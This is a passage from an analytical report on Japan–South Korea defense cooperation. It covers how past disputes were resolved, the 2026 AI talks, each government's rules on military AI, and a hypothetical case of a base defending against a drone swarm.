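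Japan broke off the talks, and the dispute stayed open until June 2024. That month, in Singapore, the defense ministers agreed on rules for encounters at sea and on regular meetings between their officials, without deciding who had been right in 2018. Leaving that question aside evidently worked, but only after South Korea elected a president who made better relations with Japan a priority.

**The threat to end GSOMIA.** In July 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of three materials that South Korean electronics companies needed. Seoul saw this as retaliation for the forced labor rulings, and on August 22 it announced that it would let GSOMIA expire in November. Under heavy pressure from the United States, it suspended that decision on November 22, hours before the deadline. South Korea formally kept the right to end the agreement at any time until March 2023, when Yoon's government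 restored it in full.

GSOMIA never lapsed, so the two militaries could keep sharing information about North Korean missiles during those years. It is the most encouraging of the older cases. Visits, exercises and regular dialogues stopped for years at a time, but GSOMIA had an immediate military use and survived, partly because the United States wanted it to.

Japan had planned to refuel South Korea's Black Eagles aerobatic team on its way to an air show in Dubai in November 2025, but refused after one of the team's aircraft took part in a drill over the disputed islets, according to The Korea Times' *Japan's defense chief in Korea for deeper defense ties* (2026). South Korea then kept a military band away from a festival in Tokyo and postponed a naval rescue exercise planned for the same month.

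Ahn and Koizumi agreed in a phone call that December to settle the matter. (That call probably explains why both governments counted the June meeting as the pair's sixth.) On January 28, 2026, the team landed at Naha, in Okinawa, and met pilots from Blue Impulse, its Japanese counterpart. Japanese forces refueled the team's aircraft there, the first time they had done so for South Korean military planes. Two days later, in Yokosuka, the ministers revived the rescue exercise, which the navies held on June 7.

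Within about seven months, the two countries had done both things that the dispute had stopped. But they had not agreed on what would happen the next time a South Korean aircraft that needed fuel had flown near the islets. In June, South Korea had still not decided on regular refueling, which critics might well have seen as a supply agreement adopted in stages.

### The shrine visit and what followed

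Koizumi visited Yasukuni Shrine in Tokyo on August 15, 2026, the anniversary of Japan's surrender in 1945, which South Korea celebrates as a national holiday marking its liberation. The shrine honors Japan's war dead, including 14 men whom the Allies held responsible as Class A war criminals. Koizumi had gone regularly on that date for years, so the visit was expected, but he was now in charge of Japan's military as it expanded. Takaichi stayed away, apparently to protect relations with China and South Korea, and senior members of her party delivered an offering on her behalf.

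Seoul protested the same day. The foreign ministry deplored what it called "anachronistic" acts by Japanese leaders. Ahn had played table tennis with Koizumi seven weeks earlier, but his ministry protested too. A director general there summoned Japan's defense attaché and lodged a strong protest about Koizumi in particular, according to The Korea Times' *Korea denounces Japanese officials' visits to Yasukuni Shrine* (2026).

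Minoru Kihara, the last defense minister to visit the shrine before Koizumi, went in August 2024, about ten weeks after he helped end the radar dispute, but the settlement held. Shrine visits offend South Koreans but do not endanger ships or aircraft, which may be one reason the ministries have recovered from them fairly quickly.

Events elsewhere also gave both sides a reason to limit the damage. CNA's *Japan defence minister says US, South Korea cooperation 'critical' for security* (2026) reports that Koizumi called cooperation with the United States and South Korea "critical" three days after the visit. Trump had just cut back the American exercises with South Korea and criticized Seoul for not helping in the war against Iran.

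Koizumi then missed the Seoul Defense Dialogue, held from September 7 to 9, which observers had widely expected him to attend. He would have met Ahn in person there for the fourth time in 2026. The Korea Herald's *Japan's defense minister to skip annual security dialogue in Seoul* (2026) linked his absence to the shrine visit but described the exact reason as unclear. Another possible reason is that Koizumi would have been negotiating with a minister who was about to leave. On August 30, President Lee had named Kang Shin-chul to replace Ahn, according to *Lee nominates 6 ministers in Cabinet reshuffle* (Park, 2026).

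Japan sent Atsushi Ando, its vice minister of defense for international affairs, who met his South Korean counterpart, Lee Doo-hee, on September 8. According to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's summary, *Vice Minister Ando's Participation in the Seoul Defense Dialogue* (2026), which does not mention AI, the two discussed regional security and defense cooperation and agreed to keep coordinating closely with the United States. The Korea Herald's *Senior defense officials of S. Korea, Japan reaffirm 3-way cooperation with US* (2026) also emphasized cooperation with the United States.

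The ministers then spoke by video on September 15. The Korea Herald wrote that relations between defense officials had soured, but Ahn offered condolences for an earthquake in Kumamoto and gave the usual assurances of trust. The call showed that the two men were still on speaking terms, but Ahn could no longer promise much because his successor had already been nominated.

AI returned to the agenda in October. Lee Doo-hee visited Japan on October 8 and 9 at Ando's invitation and paid a courtesy call on Koizumi. The vice ministers agreed to "push for" cooperation and exchanges in advanced fields such as AI and unmanned systems, The Korea Herald reported, citing South Korea's defense ministry. This is the best evidence that the June clause survived the dispute, because the two officials who had to carry it forward raised it again within eight weeks of the shrine visit. Ahn had already left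 by then, so the subject did not depend on his friendship with Koizumi.

The October wording calls for caution because it comes from an English report of a South Korean announcement, and in June the same news service had overstated the ministers' agreement with the same phrase, "push for". The October list again included unmanned systems, which the June statement had not named, but the report mentions no project, budget or date for further talks. If the translation is accurate, the officials progressed from agreeing to discuss cooperation to agreeing to pursue it, though nobody outside the ministries can check that progress.

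No meeting between Koizumi and Kang Shin-chul had been publicly reported by early December. *USFK chief, Japanese defense minister discuss regional defense cooperation* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reported on November 6 that Koizumi had met the commander of American forces in South Korea. On November 23 President Lee also nominated new foreign and unification ministers. His chief of staff said that policy direction would not change, according to Bahk (2026) in *Ex-Justice Minister Kang tapped as spy agency chief*. If the National Assembly confirms the nominees, both South Korean ministers whom Koizumi met in June will have left office within about half a year.

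### What the quick recovery is worth

The table above gives some grounds for optimism, because the interruptions have become much shorter. The ministries took more than five years to reach a settlement after the radar incident, but vice ministers were talking less than a month after the shrine visit. Both governments now seem to try to contain a dispute instead of letting it stop everything else, which is roughly what Lee recommended with his saying about the two hands.

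The comparison makes the recent period look somewhat better than it should. Locking a radar onto an aircraft is more serious than refusing to supply fuel. The radar and GSOMIA disputes also ended only after a change of president in Seoul. Both quick recoveries happened under Lee and Takaichi, who wanted good relations, so they are weak evidence of what would happen under leaders who gained votes by quarreling. The United States pushed hard to save GSOMIA in 2019, but after Trump's decision on the exercises in August, nobody can assume that it would do so again.

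The kind of cooperation that resumed matters as much as how quickly it resumed. Talks are easy to restart, because officials can hold them by video and give up nothing if they fail. The refueling at Naha and the rescue exercise are better evidence of renewed cooperation, because the first required Japan to do something it had recently refused to do and the second required both navies to send ships. All the bilateral contacts that the ministries have publicized since August have been talks. The record so far suggests that a dispute will not end the exchange of views on AI. There has been no joint AI project, so it is unclear whether one would survive a dispute.

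A dispute could damage such a project more easily than it could damage talks. If the two countries were training a shared model to recognize ships and exchanged new data every month, they would miss three updates in a three-month dispute like the one over refueling, and the engineers could catch up. After a five-year break, Japan and South Korea would probably have to start again, because navies would have repainted and refitted many of the ships in the pictures, the cameras would be different, and most of the team would be doing other jobs.

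This history is a reason to prefer some kinds of cooperation over others. A set of photographs or a report on how drone batteries perform in the cold would remain useful even if the two countries suspended cooperation the following week, provided the partner had agreed to let the recipient keep it. A command system that could not work without the other country's data would make every dispute over the islets a military risk, and whichever side was angrier could put pressure on the other by withholding data.

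## Limits on military AI that each government accepts

Different limits on military AI could end a shared project, as could a dispute over history. Suppose the two ministries trained a model to recognize ships, and South Korea then connected it to a weapon that Japan's rules would not have let Japan develop. Japan would have helped build a weapon it opposes, and might withdraw its data. The June statement mentions AI but no safeguards, so the ministers did nothing in public to prevent this.

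### Whether the talks should cover safeguards

A document that both governments have endorsed supports the view that they should share their limits on military AI with each other. The document, from the third summit on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM) in February 2026, invites states to share their policies on military AI and their methods for assessing its risks and legality. It also recommends regional cooperation through joint seminars and table-top exercises, in which officials work through an imagined crisis on paper. An exchange of views between two neighboring defense ministries is an obvious place to do this.

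The opposing view is that rules belong in wider forums, because a strict limit between only Japan and South Korea would restrict their own forces but not those of North Korea and China. Both governments have favored wider forums at the United Nations when discussing autonomous weapons.

Another objection is that safeguards would slow useful work. Suon Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, reports that people in South Korea have repeatedly blamed the slow progress of military AI on a lack of staff and organization. Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*, describes the Japanese offices responsible for AI as small and the bureaucracy around them as cautious. Neither analyst uses this to argue against safeguards, but a skeptic could argue that if a handful of officials have to negotiate common rules, they will have less time to compare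 drone trials.

These arguments concern military AI in general, so applying them to the talks between Tokyo and Seoul takes some guesswork. The objections seem much stronger against negotiating joint rules than against comparing the rules each side already has. Japan's defense ministry also believes rules can speed up projects, since companies are more willing to join if they know in advance what the ministry will allow.

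### How Japan reviews AI in new equipment

Nakatani, Koizumi's predecessor, announced Japan's rules on June 6, 2025, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025). The ministry's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) contains the full text. It applies to research and development, from the first concept until development ends, and defines AI as machine learning software.

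Officials first sort each system by risk, based on whether the AI's output affects any part of the system that can destroy something. A program that only shows a ship's lookout where other vessels are counts as low-risk. The office running the project then checks its own work and needs no separate review. If the same program told the ship's gun where to aim, the project would go to a legal and policy review before it could start.

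That review has two requirements. First, forces must be able to use the system lawfully. Reviewers ask whether its design allows it to distinguish military targets from civilians, whether it includes measures against excessive civilian harm, and whether its users could take precautions before and during an attack. Second, the system must not be a lethal autonomous weapon that operates "completely without human involvement". It must allow an appropriate level of human judgment within a responsible chain of command. If a project fails either requirement, the ministry cancels it.

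A project that passes is classed as high-risk and undergoes a technical review at several points, such as before design approval, testing and operation. The reviewers work through seven headings, checking, for example, whether the operator can step in at the right moment, whether the designers have tried to stop operators from trusting the system too much, and whether somebody could later reconstruct which data and algorithms went into it. They also check the data for bias and look for a mechanism that limits the damage if the system fails.

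In a paper it submitted to the United Nations in May 2024, Japan argued that no country should be permitted to develop or use fully autonomous lethal weapons. The guideline contains a matching requirement, but the ministry describes it as current policy, which it may revise if Japan comes to support new ideas in international talks. Hinata-Yamaguchi interprets the guideline as insisting on a human either "in" the loop, who approves each attack, or "on" the loop, who watches the system and can stop it. The guideline does not require the first, stricter arrangement.

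The Japan Times pointed out that ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects and depend on companies to disclose data that may be commercially valuable. The ministry has partly addressed the first weakness. The legal review must include legal experts, and the technical reviewers, who all come from the ministry, can ask outsiders for an opinion, though they only have to do so "as necessary".

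The guideline's limited scope may matter more. It would probably not apply to the foreign technology that Japan plans to buy for its command system, for example, because that technology would not go through Japanese research and development. The ministry decides case by case whether to apply the guideline to projects that had already started by June 2025.

### South Korea's laws

South Korea's main AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026. Article 4 of the current text exempts AI used only for national defense or national security, as defined by presidential decree (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). The act's stricter rules apply to "high-impact" civilian uses, which include the assessment of schoolchildren, according to the translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*,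 2025). The act therefore places legal duties on a program that grades pupils but not on a military program that identifies targets.

Because of the word "only", the law still covers some military AI. It would presumably cover a drone that both farmers and soldiers buy, at least when farmers use it.

A separate law may fill the gap. Thirty-three lawmakers from the ruling party and the largest opposition party submitted a bill on defense AI on January 27, 2026, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). It would create a legal framework for defense AI and a national strategy for developing it. Choi reports that the government's AI plan called for passing such a law by the middle of 2026, but it is unclear whether parliament has done so.

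The plan aimed at least as much to get AI into service as to limit it. It called for a chief AI officer for defense and a single organization in charge, because responsibility had been spread across the ministry, the procurement agency, the armed services and research institutes. These changes would not set rules for when a machine may fire, but they could help with safeguards, since it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a system when several institutions each run part of it.

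Japan and South Korea are also both bound by Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Unlike Japan's guideline, this duty covers weapons a country buys as well as those it develops, whether or not they use AI. The protocol doesn't specify how to carry out the check, and states don't have to publish the results.

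### REAIM and the summit in A Coruña

South Korea's clearest commitments on military AI are international. It started the REAIM summits with the Netherlands, held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The Seoul summit adopted a *Blueprint for Action* with principles on international law, human control and accountability, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. South Korea and the Netherlands also sponsored two resolutions on military AI at the UN General Assembly.

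The A Coruña summit was on February 4 and 5, less than a week after Koizumi and Ahn agreed in Yokosuka to start their AI talks. Under its voluntary outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, states should assess a system's risks before using it, test it for its specific intended uses, review the legality of new weapons, and keep records that allow an investigation if something goes wrong. Software that advises commanders should "support, not replace" human judgment. The document sets no minimum level of human involvement, because the level required depends on the situation, the task and the system's abilities, among other things.

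Japan and South Korea are among the 45 states listed as endorsing the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Support has fallen since the Seoul summit, whose document more than 60 states endorsed. According to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, 85 states attended the A Coruña summit, but only 40 had endorsed its declaration about three weeks later. Neither the United States nor China signed this time, although the United States had signed both earlier documents.

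The American absence is a practical problem for Japan and South Korea because so much of their cooperation also involves the United States. If they adopted the A Coruña document as their common standard, they could not expect American officials or companies to follow it. An older American-led declaration on military AI, which both countries have endorsed, might work better when all three are involved. Its provisions are much the same, including legal reviews, testing and operator training. Japan's ministry based its guideline partly on that declaration and recommends American software tools, mostly open-source, for the technical review. If South Korea used some of the same tools, the two countries could compare test results without first developing a common method.

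RSIS also lists recommendations from REAIM's expert commission that the summit left out, including a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons and a permanent forum for dialogue. Regular talks between Japan and South Korea could do a little of what that forum would have done, but only for two countries that already agree on a good deal.

The two foreign ministries held their own AI talks on the second day of the A Coruña summit, but South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did not list REAIM among the forums they discussed. Officials may have left REAIM to colleagues who handle security.

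### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They have not agreed on how to define these autonomous weapons. An expert group took over the work in 2017 and adopted its latest report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

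Three days later, Japan praised that report and called for rules that are "both universal and effective". In its *Statement delivered by Ambassador Ichikawa Tomiko* (2026), the Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament stressed that the CCW has 128 parties, including major players, and that the rules should command consensus. Japan's support for consensus limits how much it can expect to achieve, because it wants the countries most interested in building fully autonomous lethal weapons to agree to prohibit them.

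South Korea has taken a similar view of the forum. The Republic of Korea's *Working paper* (November 2025) calls the expert group the most appropriate place to develop rules and warns against "hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion". The paper does not discuss how much control a person should have over a weapon. It refers readers to a joint explanation with other states for more detail, so the omission is not evidence that South Korea opposes such control.

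Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), on behalf of 39 parties, supported moving on to negotiations based on the group's draft text. France and Germany were among the 39, but Japan and South Korea were not. They were also not among the seven countries that proposed starting negotiations before the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

That conference ended in Geneva on November 21 with a compromise. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the conference chair described this as an agreement to start drafting an international instrument. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening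 the text.

The result was close to what Tokyo and Seoul had asked for, since the work stays in the CCW and continues by consensus. Neither government blocked it, though any party could have. But the result weakens the argument for leaving safeguards to wider forums, because both militaries will buy large numbers of drones before 2028 and the rules from the CCW talks in Geneva may not bind anyone.

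| Point | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| National rules on military AI | Defense ministry guideline on research and development, 2025 | Defense AI bill, submitted in January 2026; AI Basic Act exempts purely military AI |
| Fully autonomous lethal weapons | Will not develop them; wants them prohibited internationally | Not addressed in its November 2025 UN paper |
| Human judgment | "Appropriate level", within a chain of command | Appropriate to the situation, under the A Coruña document |
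| A Coruña document, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Where to write rules on autonomous weapons | CCW, by consensus | CCW, through the expert group |
| Joint statement of 39 parties, 2025 | Did not join | Did not join |

The two governments don't contradict each other on any of these points. Japan has been more specific about what it would refuse to build, while South Korea has done more to bring other countries into the discussion.

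### A test case: defending a base against drones

Suppose 20 small drones approach an air base together at 40 meters per second, and the base's radar first detects them 2 kilometers away. The defenders have 50 seconds. If an operator needs five seconds to look at each drone and approve a shot, the operator will have approved shots at only 10 of them by the time they arrive.

The obvious solution is to let the system fire by itself. An officer would switch on an automatic mode for one part of the sky for ten minutes, then watch a screen, ready to stop it. A machine learning program would decide which objects were hostile drones, and the gun would shoot at them. In this mode the gun would be an autonomous weapon. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to negotiate a new protocol on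 such weapons. Warships of both countries, however, have long carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles.

**Japan.** If Japan developed the system, it could not be low-risk, because the program's output controls a gun. The legal reviewers would ask whether the program might mistake a civilian helicopter for a drone, where shells that miss would land, and whether the base could close the airspace before firing. They would then have to decide whether the weapon operated with no human involvement.

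The gun probably would not violate the guideline, because an officer chooses the area and time and can stop it, and the guideline does not require a person to approve each shot. The ministry could also argue that the gun uses no lethal force, since its targets are uncrewed. That argument is weaker, because a shell that destroys a drone can also kill a helicopter crew.

The technical review would be harder to pass. If the gun attacks a new target every two seconds, and the officer needs four seconds to notice a mistake and press the button, the gun may attack two more targets before it stops. Reviewers would have to decide whether this is "appropriate" control. They might ask for a slower rate of fire against anything larger than a small drone, or for a program that holds fire when a target's identification is uncertain.

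The guideline would not apply to the same gun if Japan bought it finished from abroad, or if engineers had written the rules for recognizing drones by hand ("anything smaller than this and slower than that") instead of using machine learning. A gun with hand-written rules might well make more mistakes than one that uses machine learning. Japan would still have to follow international law in both cases.

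**South Korea.** The AI Basic Act would not apply to a system that only the military used. Under the A Coruña document, South Korea should test the gun for this use, assess its risks, review its legality, train its operators and keep records of what it did. None of this would forbid the automatic mode. South Korea also seems comfortable with some automation of this kind, since Choi reports that its plans for AI in missile defense include "automated engagement management".

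Choi worries about the speed of such systems. When both sides react faster, they have less time to talk before fighting starts, and a program that misjudges a situation can escalate a crisis nobody wanted. Shooting down a drone over a South Korean base carries a fairly small risk of escalation. The risk would be much greater if the same program were used against crewed North Korean aircraft near the border, and neither government distinguishes between the two uses in its published texts.

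They also leave open how long an officer may keep the automatic mode on, what the gun should do if it loses contact with the officer, and how many false alarms are acceptable. Commanders may have answers in classified orders, which would be normal, but the two ministries would then have to ask each other to find out whether they agree.

Sharing data would also complicate Japan's reviews, because its guideline requires a record of the data and methods behind a system for later checking. If the program had learned to recognize drones partly from South Korean images, Japan would need to know how South Korean analysts had collected and labeled them. If Japanese reviewers then wanted an outside expert's opinion, they might have to show that expert secret South Korean material, which GSOMIA allows only under strict conditions. The ministries would need to settle this before exchanging the images.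 They could start by working through the case of the 20 drones in a table-top exercise, using invented numbers and no classified information.
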